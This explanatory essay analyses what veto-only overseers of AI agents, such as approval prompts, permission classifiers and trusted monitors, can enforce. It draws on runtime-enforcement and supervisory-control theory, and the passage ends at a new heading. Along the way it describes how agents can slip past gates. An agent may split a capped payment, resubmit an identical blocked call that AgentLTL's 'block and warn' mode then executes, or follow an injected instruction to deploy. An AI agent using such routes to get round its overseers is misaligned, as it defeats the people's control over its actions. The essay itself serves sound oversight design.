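# What Veto-Only Overseers Can and Cannot Guarantee About AI Behaviour

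## What a veto-only overseer is

A veto-only overseer is a person, a program or a model that can accept or reject what an AI system proposes but cannot change it. Examples include a filter that withholds a chatbot's answer and a programmer who clicks "approve" or "deny" before a coding assistant runs a command. The AI system therefore determines the content of anything the overseer accepts, down to the last word or digit.

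Vetoes of this kind have become common with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to send an email, edit a file or move money. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 let the user approve or reject individual operations while the agent works, thereby "retaining a veto over high-stakes actions". Some companies use software for this instead. Ferrao and Kumar (2026), in *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, describe coding agents in which a separate model, rather than a human, approves or blocks an action before it runs.

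### One payment, from request to fallback

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, develops a theory of such arrangements using the example of an assistant that can send email and transfer money for its user. One rule caps how much the assistant may transfer to any single recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is €1,000, and the user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's €1,400 invoice.

The assistant is the *proposer*. Its *proposal* is a call to the transfer tool, with the supplier's name and the amount filled in. The call must then pass the *gate*, the point where the overseer allows or blocks a proposal before it takes effect. In Ray's model, a gate can use the proposal itself, the record of actions that have already taken effect, and, where a rule requires judgement, scores from one or more models that assess the proposal. A cap requires no judgement. The record shows nothing sent to this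 supplier today, but the proposed 1,400 exceeds the cap of 1,000, so the *verdict* is a block. Ray treats a block as a "no-op", an action with no outside effect, so the supplier's running total stays at zero.

A veto works only if the software enforces it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of the stop controls in agent frameworks, states the assumption behind them: no gated action runs while a decision is pending, and the decision then determines what happens. If a payment has already gone through by the time a person clicks "reject", the click can't stop it.

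Designers choose what the assistant learns about a refusal. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes an approval feature in a toolkit for building agents. When a reviewer rejects a call, the model receives an error message that names the call and includes the reviewer's reason, if there is one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, receives each denial with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. In a *closed loop*, a refusal can change what the agent proposes next, so Ray wants anyone who evaluates a gate to report whether the agent can see the gate's blocks, and to rerun the same tasks with and without the gate.

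Suppose the message mentions the cap. The assistant now proposes a transfer of €1,000 and plans to send the remaining €400 tomorrow. The gate allows the transfer because it is within the cap. The assistant, not the overseer, chose the amount of the payment. Because the rule concerns only daily totals, the overseer did not consider whether the supplier accepts part-payment, or whether the person who set the cap would be happy to see an invoice split over two days.

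The second and third attempts could also have failed, so some designs set a *limit on retries*. Claude Code's limit is three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The *fallback* is whatever happens when the overseer rejects a proposal and nothing replaces it. After reaching the limit, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user, or ends the process if it is running without an interface and there is nobody to ask. In the invoice example, the mildest fallback is that the assistant leaves the invoice unpaid and tells the user.

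These last two parts can decide whether an arrangement contains a veto at all. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework that checks agents' tool calls against procedural rules, offers four settings for handling a broken rule. A "hard stop" prevents the call and ends the run. A "soft block" prevents the call and returns an error from which the agent may correct itself, but becomes a hard stop after a set number of blocked attempts. "Tolerate" only logs a warning. "Block and warn" prevents the call and warns the agent, but if the agent's next call is byte-for-byte identical, the framework treats it as a deliberate override and executes it. Under that setting, the assistant could pay the full €1,400 by submitting the same payment twice in a row. This may be sensible for minor rules, where the checker is wrong more often than the agent, but it lets the proposer overrule the block, so the overseer can only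 delay the action, not veto it.

### Powers beyond saying no

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, quote a definition of control from the management literature: the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". A veto-only overseer has most of that list and lacks the first item. It cannot start anything. (Manheim and Homewood would file a veto under "control", which prevents failures before or during operation, and keep "oversight" mainly for detecting and remedying them afterwards. Ordinary usage is looser.)

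In the payment case, an overseer that *rejects* stops the €1,400 transfer and lets the assistant keep working. One that *halts* ends the whole run, including whatever else the assistant was doing. One that can *substitute* or *edit* changes the amount to €1,000 and sends that. One that can *force* an action can do something the assistant never proposed, such as reversing yesterday's payment.

Common safeguards combine these powers differently. Content filters screen the prompts that go into a language model or the answers that come out. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filters that only detect and reject from "mitigation filters", which may also modify the text. Approval prompts vary with their configuration. LangChain's lets a reviewer approve a tool call, reject it, edit its arguments, or answer in place of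 a tool whose purpose is to ask the user something, but a developer can restrict any given tool to "approve" and "reject". A permission classifier, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, is a model that approves or rejects an agent's actions in place of a human.

*Trusted monitoring* is harder to classify. In this protocol, which Ferrao and Kumar credit to Greenblatt and colleagues, a weaker model that people trust not to cause harm reads what a stronger, untrusted agent did and rates how suspicious it looks. Humans then audit the highest-rated actions. *Back to Basics* (2026) formally defines the monitor $M$ as taking the user's task $x$ and some view $\mathcal{T}'$ of the agent's trajectory, meaning its sequence of tool calls and their results, and returning a score $s = M(x, \mathcal{T}')$. A human reviews the trajectory only if $s$ exceeds a threshold $q_\alpha$, which the designers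 set so that at most a share $\alpha$ of harmless trajectories scores above it. Because human time is scarce, $\alpha$ has to be small, and the best monitor catches the most malicious trajectories within that limit. The definition doesn't require the agent to wait for the score, and the actions in the trajectory have already run, since it contains their results. A monitor of this kind therefore has a veto only if a developer holds back the next action until the score or the human has cleared it.

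| Safeguard | Reject | Halt | Edit or substitute | Force an action | What else it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter, detection only | yes | no | no | no | |
| Content filter, mitigation | yes | no | yes | no | |
| Approval prompt, approve or reject | yes | no | no | no | can give a reason |
| Approval prompt with editing | yes | no | yes | no | can give a reason |
| Permission classifier (Claude Code) | yes | after repeated denials | no | no | explains; escalates to the user |
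| Trusted monitoring | only if the action waits | no | no | no | scores; escalates to a human |

The detection-only filter and the two-button prompt are pure vetoes. So are Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, trained filters on what a chatbot reads and writes, when they only block. The permission classifier can also explain its decisions and escalate them, but it is still only a veto. A reviewer who rejects a file write and suggests the archive folder instead influences the next proposal, perhaps decisively, but the agent still writes that proposal and may ignore the suggestion. Escalation passes the decision to someone else, who may have wider powers.

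Editing differs from vetoing because the action that runs is no longer the one the agent produced. LangChain's software therefore adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call and that it should not issue the original again. The documentation advises reviewers to edit sparingly, since large changes can lead the model to re-evaluate its approach and run the tool several times.

Monitors with no veto are at the weak end of the range. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies have models review transcripts of their in-house agents after the actions have run and flag suspicious activity for human reviewers. At the strong end, Tallam (2026) argues in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that "allow" and "deny" are not enough for supervising agents, and proposes six further responses: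 pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. An overseer with only a veto could use four of them. Pausing, deferring and escalating only postpone the decision or pass it on, and narrowing removes some of the agent's permissions, which amounts to refusing a whole class of proposals in advance. The other two go beyond a veto, because modifying substitutes a different action for the proposed one and rolling back a completed action means forcing a new one. Failsafes, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists alongside filtering and shutdown among deployers' options, can also involve an action that no agent proposed.

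### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a veto-only overseer receives 1,000 proposals in a week, of which 20 are harmful. It blocks 18 of the harmful proposals and mistakenly blocks 49 of the harmless ones.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Harmless | 931 | 49 | 980 |
| All | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of harmful proposals that the gate lets through: 2 of 20, or 10%. The *false-block rate* is the share of harmless proposals that the gate rejects: 49 of 980, or 5%. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all proposals that pass: 933 of 1,000, or 93.3%. Engineers often write "false-negative rate" for the first and "false-positive rate" for the second, as Anthropic does. If a share $q$ of proposals is harmful, the miss rate is $m$ and the false-block rate is $f$, the acceptance rate is

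$$a = qm + (1-q)(1-f).$$

Each rate has its own denominator. The false-block rate is the share of harmless proposals that the overseer blocks, not the share of blocks that are mistakes. In the table, the false-block rate is 5%, but 49 of the 67 blocks (73%) are mistakes because harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. The rates also depend on the unit being scored. *Back to Basics* scores whole trajectories, while Anthropic counts single actions. At a false-block rate of 5% per action, an agent that submits 100 harmless actions during a task would face about five false blocks.

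The acceptance rate is the easiest of the three to collect, since nobody has to know which proposals were harmful, but it is also the least informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading, which may be right, but the figure alone can't establish it. A reviewer who rejects 30 of the same 1,000 proposals has a 97% acceptance rate whether those 30 include all 20 harmful ones, for a miss rate of zero, or none of them, for a miss rate of 100%. To tell these two reviewers apart, someone has to show them proposals known to be harmful and count how many they approve.

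### What people want from a veto

The most ambitious hope is that forbidden acts never happen. Ray calls a gate "sound" if the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the proposer submits and in whatever order. The transfer cap is a good candidate for sound enforcement, since a program can check it by addition and any breach would show at a definite moment. Rules whose breaches show at a definite moment are called *safety properties*.

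Another rule in Ray's example forbids emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list. Deciding whether a text contains personal information takes judgement, and a checker will sometimes judge wrongly, so it cannot guarantee that the rule is never broken. In such cases people want the risk to stay below a bound, for instance that no more than 5% of the assistant's runs contain a forbidden email.

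They also want useful work to get done. The false-block rate captures this only partly, because a task can fail even when the gate is right about every action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that blocking unsafe individual actions does not automatically ensure safe task completion. A requirement that something eventually happen, such as a task being finished, is a *liveness property*, and an overseer that can only refuse cannot directly make anything happen.

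It can easily satisfy the other two wants, though, by refusing everything. On the 1,000 proposals, that gives a miss rate of zero, a false-block rate of 100% and an acceptance rate of zero. Ball and colleagues rule this out by definition, since they count a prompt filter as a solution only if it accepts innocent prompts with high probability. Without a condition like this, an overseer that blocked every payment would count as enforcing the €1,000 cap perfectly.

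## Which rules a faultless veto can enforce

Long before AI agents existed, computer scientists had a definition of enforcement that excludes an overseer who refuses everything. They used it to work out which rules a veto can enforce when the checker never makes a mistake, and many things people ordinarily want are not among those rules.

### Traces and bad prefixes

A *trace* is the record of a system's actions in the order they happened. In Ray's model, an action has a type and some data, such as a transfer with a recipient and an amount, and the trace omits blocked proposals. Traces may be infinitely long, since an assistant has no fixed last action. A rule $P$ is the set of infinite traces that comply with it.

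A *bad prefix* is the beginning of a trace that has already broken the rule for good: whatever follows, the whole cannot comply. Under the cap, two transfers of €600 to one supplier on the same day form a bad prefix. A safety property is a rule for which every violating trace has one. In symbols,

$$x \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists n\ \forall y:\ x_{\le n}\,y \notin P,$$

where $x_{\le n}$ stands for the first $n$ actions of the trace $x$, and $y$ for any continuation. With a liveness property, by contrast, every finite trace has some continuation that complies. "The assistant eventually replies to the user" is a liveness property, because after a thousand silent steps a reply can still come.

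Many practical requirements, such as "pay the invoice without exceeding the cap", combine safety and liveness. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) cites a proof by Alpern and Schneider that any rule about single traces splits into a safety part and a liveness part. A designer can therefore use a gate to enforce the safety part, but needs another mechanism for the liveness part.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require an enforcement mechanism to be both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything it lets out obeys the rule. It is *transparent* if it leaves the meaning of a program's actions unchanged whenever the program would have obeyed the rule anyway. A monitor that outputs nothing is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks the actions of compliant programs. Ray calls a gate "effective" if it has both qualities, and uses a strict version of transparency, under which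 the gate may not block or alter any action of a compliant trace.

### Halting a program, or only refusing a step

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and much of the protection inside operating systems work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

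In the proof, the monitor sees only the current run, so it can enforce a rule only if each run passes or fails regardless of other runs. The monitor also can't see future steps. If a program takes a step that breaks the rule unless a later step repairs it, the program may stop before the repair, so the monitor must treat the unrepaired state as a violation already. Finally, the monitor must act at a particular moment, so every violation must be detectable after finitely many steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

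Schneider illustrates the limit with a customer who pays for a service. Once the seller has been paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't prevent the seller from doing nothing.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that halting monitors can enforce exactly those safety properties that a computer can check and that an empty run satisfies. The second condition excludes only one checkable safety property, the one that no run satisfies. No monitor can enforce it, because every possible output would violate it.

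Most gates on AI agents reject a step and let the agent carry on, but they can enforce almost no rules that halting the agent could not. In a 2003 report, Ligatti and colleagues modelled monitors that drop individual actions and proved that these too enforce exactly the safety properties, provided that the program might attempt any sequence of actions and that compliant sequences must pass unchanged, step by step. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) shows that software can write such monitors automatically from rules in the safety part of a formal logic.

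The word "almost" covers cases where dropping an action makes no difference. Suppose users must authenticate when they log in, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the authenticated one alone. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can drop the unauthenticated login and wait. If the authenticated login follows, the user has lost nothing, and if it never comes, the monitor has still blocked the improper one. A monitor that can only halt cannot do this, because halting at the first login also prevents the second.

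Vetoes can also be combined. If one gate enforces the transfer cap and another forbids emails after a certain event, Schneider's analysis implies that running both enforces both rules. Refusing more actions can't break a safety property, though it can make the system less useful.

### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues also studied a stronger monitor, the *edit automaton*, which can suppress an action and insert it later. Their example is a market where anyone who takes $n$ apples must pay for $n$ apples. When a customer's program tries to take three apples, the monitor suppresses the action but lets the program continue as if it had succeeded. If the program then pays for three apples, the monitor releases both actions together. If it does anything else, the monitor issues a warning and cancels the transaction, so no apples leave the market unpaid.

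This technique enforces what Ligatti and colleagues call *infinite renewal* properties. An infinite trace satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. In the market example, this means the accounts must balance infinitely often, and each time they do, the monitor can release whatever it has been holding. Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit.

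Even an edit automaton can't enforce the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program might open a second file before closing the first, a third before closing the second, and so on forever. It eventually closes each file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions it has withheld.

For AI agents the larger obstacle is that many actions can't wait. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then watch how the program handles the reply, because there will be no reply. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore class sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. The 2003 report shows more generally that a monitor that must pass each compliant action before the next one arrives can enforce only safety properties, even if it can edit. Ligatti and colleagues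 consider this requirement the right standard for interactive programs, which need a result from one action before they can continue. An agent that searches a database and uses the results to choose its next step is such a program.

### Ray's theorem

Ray's Theorem 1 adapts these results to gates on AI agents, whose actions may be irreversible and can carry endlessly varied data. It covers gates whose memory consists of a finite number of internal states, a fixed number of slots for stored values, and counters that can be kept separately for each recipient or other key. Where a rule requires judgement, the theorem assumes an *oracle* that always correctly answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions. Provided at least one trace satisfies a rule, such a gate can effectively enforce it if and only if the rule is a safety property and this kind of memory, with the oracle's help, is enough to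 recognise which prefixes are still good.

Ray's email and payments assistant works under three rules, all of them safety properties:

| Rule | What the gate needs |
|---|---|
| Never email personal information to anyone outside an approved list | the list, and an oracle for "contains personal information" |
| Never transfer more than the cap to one recipient in a day | a running total per recipient and day, and a clock that the gate can trust |
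| After the user revokes access, send nothing more | a record of whether revocation has happened |

A program can check the revocation rule as exactly as it can check the cap. The email rule depends on a fallible judge, so no real gate enforces it as faultlessly as the theorem describes.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient. The gate keeps track of the trace so far and checks whether adding each proposed action would leave the trace good. If so, it allows the action, and otherwise it blocks it. This enforcement is sound because a trace can break a safety property only by completing a bad prefix, which the gate never allows. It is also transparent because every prefix of a compliant trace is good, so the gate never blocks an action in one. The gate can always block safely, because blocking adds nothing to a trace that was already good.

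Any rule that a gate effectively enforces must be a safety property. If it weren't, some trace $x$ would break the rule without having a bad prefix, so after every step of $x$ there would still be some way to continue and comply. Suppose the actions of $x$ are proposed to the gate one at a time. At each step $t$, the history and the proposal are identical to those of some compliant trace $z^{(t)}$, which may differ from step to step. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action in $z^{(t)}$, and because the gate has the same information in both cases, it also allows the action in $x$. The gate therefore allows every action of $x$, which contradicts the assumption that it enforces the rule.

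Randomizing the gate's decisions doesn't help. To be transparent, a randomized gate would have to allow each of these actions with probability one, so it would still allow all of $x$ with probability one.

Ray's proof, as written, has an error at the end. It derives the contradiction from a bad prefix in $x$, but $x$ was chosen because it has none. The conclusion holds if we define soundness as Ligatti and colleagues do, which requires the whole output to obey the rule, not merely avoid bad prefixes.

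### A payment that must be followed by a confirmation

Ray's Proposition 1 applies the theorem to a rule many businesses would like to have, that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. No finite trace can break this rule, because the confirmation may still come next even after a payment and a million unrelated actions.

Suppose the assistant proposes a payment. If the gate allows it, the money is gone, and the assistant may never send the confirmation. No later refusal could fix that, so allowing the payment sacrifices soundness. If the gate blocks the payment, it sacrifices transparency, because the assistant may have been about to pay and confirm, exactly as the rule requires. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived and then release both, but it can't do this when an irreversible payment has to be made now. Ray shows that replacing the payment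 with another action wouldn't make this rule enforceable either.

The designer can change the rule instead. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, since a gate can block any payment that lacks one. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system built to enforce rules about order. Its rule language includes the terms "Before" and "After", and it checks tool calls as the model generates them.

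Adding a deadline also turns the original rule into a safety property. For example, the rule could allow the assistant at most ten other actions between a payment and its confirmation. After the tenth, the overseer blocks everything except the confirmation. The assistant can still do nothing further, like Schneider's seller, so the rule doesn't guarantee that the confirmation is ever sent. A veto can't enforce a deadline of ten minutes, because the overseer can't stop time from passing.

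### Why the gate needs a memory

The other half of Ray's condition is about the gate's memory. Suppose the assistant proposes four payments to the same supplier on one day, under the €1,000 cap. One gate keeps a running total, and another checks only the current proposal.

| Proposed payment | Total so far, gate with memory | Verdict with memory | Verdict without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 | €0 | allow | allow |
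| €400 | €400 | allow | allow |
| €400 | €800 | block | allow |
| €200 | €800 | allow | allow |

The first gate lets through exactly €1,000. The gate without memory lets through €1,400, although no single payment comes near the cap. Lowering its limit per payment doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant can repeat a payment of any allowed amount $v$ until the total passes the cap $c$, which takes at most $\lfloor c/v \rfloor + 1$ payments. The only sound gate without memory is therefore one that blocks every payment. The total must also count only payments that go through. If the first gate had added the blocked €400, it would have wrongly refused the final €200.

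Some rules need very little memory. Schneider gives the example of a program that may not send messages after it has read a file, where the monitor only has to remember whether the program has read one. Other rules require the gate to track data. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents and gives an example rule that forbids uploading any file the agent copied from a protected one and has not rewritten since. To enforce this rule, the gate must remember which files are copies and notice when the agent rewrites one.

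This works only if the gate recognises the relevant actions. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, *Tether*'s rule can be exact. If it has a general command line instead, the gate receives each action as a string of text, and the rule can only be approximate. Schneider raised the same difficulty in 2000, noting that a ban on sending messages covers only the ways of sending them that the rule's author has identified. Some of these ways may lie deep inside the system. A gate can therefore apply its definition of "send" without error and still enforce less than its owner intended.

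Current defences often lack the memory needed to enforce rules about sequences of actions. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that ship with agents apply rules to single tool calls or prompts, but harm can come from a sequence of calls that each look ordinary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* likewise concludes that monitors that check agents as they run give guarantees for only one step or a few steps.

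A richer memory, however, can make it harder to tell in advance whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray proves that no program can answer this question for all rule sets if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and that the gate can test for zero. A program can always answer it for caps and quotas, whose counters only rise, if the rules also keep their counters separate and compare them only with fixed limits.

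### Rules about more than one run

Suppose the assistant reads its user's medical file and then emails a colleague, "Let's meet on Tuesday at ten." The message contains no personal information, so a faultless gate allows it under Ray's email rule. But if the assistant would have proposed eleven for a different diagnosis, a colleague who knows its habits can infer the diagnosis from the meeting time.

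Whether the email reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have written in a run that never took place. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a *hyperproperty* as a rule that applies to a system's whole set of possible runs. One example in the paper is a program that prints 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. It satisfies the rule that a program's possible outputs must not depend on the secret, because it can print 0 or 1 whatever the secret is. A program that always prints the secret breaks this rule. Yet both programs can print 1 when the secret is 1, and an observer who sees only that run can't tell which program produced it.

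A veto can even cause a violation of a rule about information flow. If a program prints a random bit unrelated to a secret bit, and a gate blocks the output whenever it differs from the secret, then any bit that is printed reveals the secret. A veto cannot cause a violation of a safety property in this way, because removing runs from a compliant system always leaves a compliant system. Schneider points out that this is not true of rules about information flow.

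The usual remedy is to enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. If the assistant may send nothing after opening the medical file, it can't reveal by email what it read. But the gate is then not transparent with respect to the original rule, because it also blocks every later email that would have been harmless.

Rules about averages raise a related problem. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish requiring a service's mean response time to be under one second in each run from requiring the mean over all runs to be under one second. Each run can be checked against the first rule on its own, but under the second, whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. Many demands on AI systems are of the second kind, so no single output breaks them. For example, a medical chatbot may be required to be wrong in fewer than 1% of cases, or a hiring assistant to recommend men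 and women at similar rates.

A gate with a long memory can help here, because the cases it has to compare actually happened. It could treat a year of recommendations as one trace and block any recommendation that would push the running gap between the rates for men and women above a fixed number. This rule is a safety property, but it differs from the rule about overall rates because the decision on a candidate depends on who applied earlier. A longer memory doesn't help with the ten o'clock meeting, where the gate would need to make a comparison with an email that the assistant never wrote.

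### What an idle assistant already satisfies

An assistant that does nothing obeys every rule in Ray's class. If the empty trace were a bad prefix, every trace would break the rule, and the theorem excludes such rules. A veto therefore can't enforce a rule that an idle assistant would break, such as a requirement to answer the question, book the flight or finish the report.

Part of truthfulness is a safety property. A gate with an oracle for truth could enforce "never state a falsehood" perfectly, because every false statement appears at a definite moment. It could also enforce completeness, for instance by blocking any drug advice that leaves out a serious side effect. But if the model has the wrong answer, the gate can only withhold it, and the user still doesn't have the truth unless the model produces it on another attempt.

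A refusal can nevertheless help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before each action raised the rate of task success on a benchmark. The checks blocked actions that would have made success impossible by silently corrupting data the task depended on, but the agent still had to do the work.

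## Why a veto must come before the last refusable step

The gate in Ray's theorem can refuse every action that ends up in a trace. Real agents also set off events that nobody submits for approval. For example, the overseer can't refuse a bank's response to a transfer, and a software update that has started installing may finish on its own. If such an event could make an acceptable situation forbidden, the overseer has to refuse an earlier action, while it can still prevent the event.

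In the 1980s, control engineers worked out how early a veto must come. *Supervisory control theory*, which Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987), covers systems that change through separate events, such as factories and communication networks. A *supervisor* watches the events and can prevent only the *controllable* ones. Ramadge and Wonham's *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989) gives a machine breaking down and a network losing a packet as examples of *uncontrollable* events. The supervisor also cannot make anything happen. Wonham, Cai and Rudie explain in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (2018) that the name "supervisor" marks this limit, since engineers normally use "controller" for something that forces events.

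Gu and Zhu (2026) apply the theory to AI agents in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*. They class an agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, because software can refuse them. They class tool results, human decisions, incoming messages and incidents as uncontrollable.

Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences the system could produce, and $K$ the set the designer wants to allow. A supervisor can hold the system to $K$ only if

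$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K},$$

where $\Sigma_u$ is the set of uncontrollable events and $\overline{K}$ contains the sequences in $K$ and all their beginnings. In words, if an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed sequence, the longer sequence must be allowed too. When $K$ fails this test, the designer has to settle for a smaller set that passes. There is always a single largest one, though it may be empty, because merging any two sets that pass gives another that passes.

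Designers want the largest set because, as Wonham and colleagues point out, disabling every controllable event often meets the specification trivially. They also want the supervisor to be *nonblocking*, which means that the system can still finish the task from every point it reaches. This is weaker than a liveness property because it doesn't ensure that the task will be finished.

### Removing states until nothing changes

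Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, numbered 0 to 4. Each animal has its own doors. The supervisor can shut every door except one, which lets the cat pass between rooms 1 and 3. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. They must never be in the same room, and both must always be able to return to where they started.

Of the 25 combinations of positions, the designer first removes the five in which the animals share a room, then removes every combination from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed one. When the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they are still apart, but the supervisor can't stop the cat from walking into room 3. The designer therefore removes that combination, along with the one in which the animals are swapped.

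Next, the designer removes combinations from which the animals can't get home. Suppose the cat is in room 0 and the mouse is in room 3. The cat can leave only for room 3, where the mouse is, or for room 1, which would create a combination the designer has already removed. The mouse can leave only for room 0, where the cat is. The supervisor would have to shut every door, leaving both animals safe but unable to move. Each removal can make others necessary, so the designer repeats the process until nothing changes.

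The supervisor then allows a controllable event exactly when it leads to a remaining combination. If the cat leaves room 2, the supervisor keeps the mouse in room 4. If the mouse leaves first, the supervisor keeps the cat in room 2 and lets the mouse visit rooms 0 and 3. The animals can reach six of the 25 combinations.

Gu and Zhu write the first part of the process as an iteration. If $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of states the system can reach and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of forbidden ones, then

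$$W_0 = \mathcal{Q} \setminus \mathcal{B}, \qquad W_{j+1} = W_j \setminus \mathrm{UPre}(\mathcal{Q} \setminus W_j),$$

where $\mathrm{UPre}(Y)$ contains the states from which one uncontrollable event leads into $Y$. The iteration stops at a set $K^\star$, the states from which no chain of uncontrollable events, however long, ends in a forbidden state. Alternating this with the removal of states that can't reach a finish gives a set $K^\uparrow$, which may be smaller.

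A safe and nonblocking supervisor exists if and only if the starting state is in $K^\uparrow$. The supervisor that disables exactly the controllable events leading out of $K^\uparrow$ is safe because uncontrollable events never lead out of that set. It is also the most permissive, because every state reachable under any other safe and nonblocking supervisor survives every round of removals and so lies in $K^\uparrow$.

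A computer can do all this in advance, so the gate only has to look up each proposal in a table. The difficulty is the number of states. Wonham and colleagues note that ten machines with five states each already give about ten million combinations. Engineers have still used the theory to design a supervisor for an MRI scanner's patient support system, which has more than six billion states. As of 2018, however, there were few realistic industrial applications.

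### A release agent in five configurations

The main example in Gu and Zhu is an agent that releases software. It plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, and, if the results are good, asks a human for approval. It may then start a *rollout*, which puts the new version into use. An incident may freeze all releases at any time. A state is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze.

The model is a *Petri net*, a diagram in which actions use up and produce marks. The placement of the marks is the state. A human approval produces one mark and starting a rollout uses it up, so the number of rollouts can never exceed the number of approvals. A stored "approved" note wouldn't enforce this limit, because the agent could rely on it twice. If a document contains a hidden instruction to deploy immediately, the gate blocks the rollout however persuasive the wording is, because there is no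 mark to use up.

The five configurations differ in what the supervisor can refuse and in what can happen to a rollout once it has started.

| Configuration | Possible states | Safe states ($K^\star$) | Safe and able to finish ($K^\uparrow$) | States reached under the supervisor | Can the agent deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One-step rollout; supervisor can stop its completion | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
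| 2. As 1, but a frozen rollout can be cancelled | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| 3. As 2, but freezes can end | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| 4. As 3, but a rollout completes by itself | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| 5. As 4, but with a separate publishing step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In configuration 1, a freeze lasts forever, so a rollout caught by one is safe but can never finish. Neither can a run that is holding an unused approval. Since an incident may follow any approval, the supervisor avoids such unfinishable runs by preventing the human from approving anything. Configuration 2 lets the agent cancel a rollout caught by a freeze, but a run with an unused approval still can't finish, so nothing is deployed. In configuration 3, freezes can end, so the agent can hold the approval until then and deploy.

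These three configurations assume that the supervisor can stop a rollout from completing. In reality, the deployment infrastructure completes it without further action by the agent, as configuration 4 models. If releases are frozen during a rollout, its completion leads directly to a forbidden state, so the designer removes the state with a frozen rollout. An incident during an unfrozen rollout leads to that removed state, so the designer also removes the state with an unfrozen rollout. This reduces the safe states from 28 to 26, none of which has a rollout under way, so a safe supervisor can never let a rollout start. Approvals therefore become useless, and removing the two states that hold an approval leaves 24.

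The supervisor in configuration 4 is nonblocking only because a failed check or a rejected review counts as finishing, and every run that finishes under it has failed. It also depends on disabling the reviewer's approval, which no real gate can do. If approvals and test results are uncontrollable too, the removals continue all the way back to the original request. Asking for a review becomes unsafe because the reviewer might approve, and passing the tests then becomes a dead end because the only next step is to ask for a review. Only the six finished states remain, and the starting state isn't one of them, so no supervisor is both safe and nonblocking.

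The fault is in the deployment mechanism, so a cleverer supervisor wouldn't help. In configuration 5, a completed rollout only reaches a staging area, and a separate publishing step makes it live. The supervisor can refuse that step, so if an incident arrives while the release is in staging, it blocks publication until the freeze ends. With this change, the only states to remove are the two forbidden ones, and the agent can deploy. This remains true when approvals and test results are uncontrollable.

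The verdict on configuration 4 may seem harsh, since the procedure treats a remote possibility and a near-certainty alike. At the rates that Gu and Zhu assume elsewhere in the example, an incident would overtake about one in 51 started rollouts. A company might accept that risk for a minor app but not for a hospital's software.

The paper also reports a simulation of the release process, using a scripted proposer that sometimes follows an injected instruction to deploy and sometimes acts too early by mistake. Even with no injections, a classifier that blocked only injected proposals allowed an unauthorized deployment in about 15% of runs, because it didn't stop the mistakes. The gate allowed none, as its design guarantees, and every task finished, though the gate refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. However, the script always continued after a refusal, and a language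 model might not.

### A second step for deleting a database

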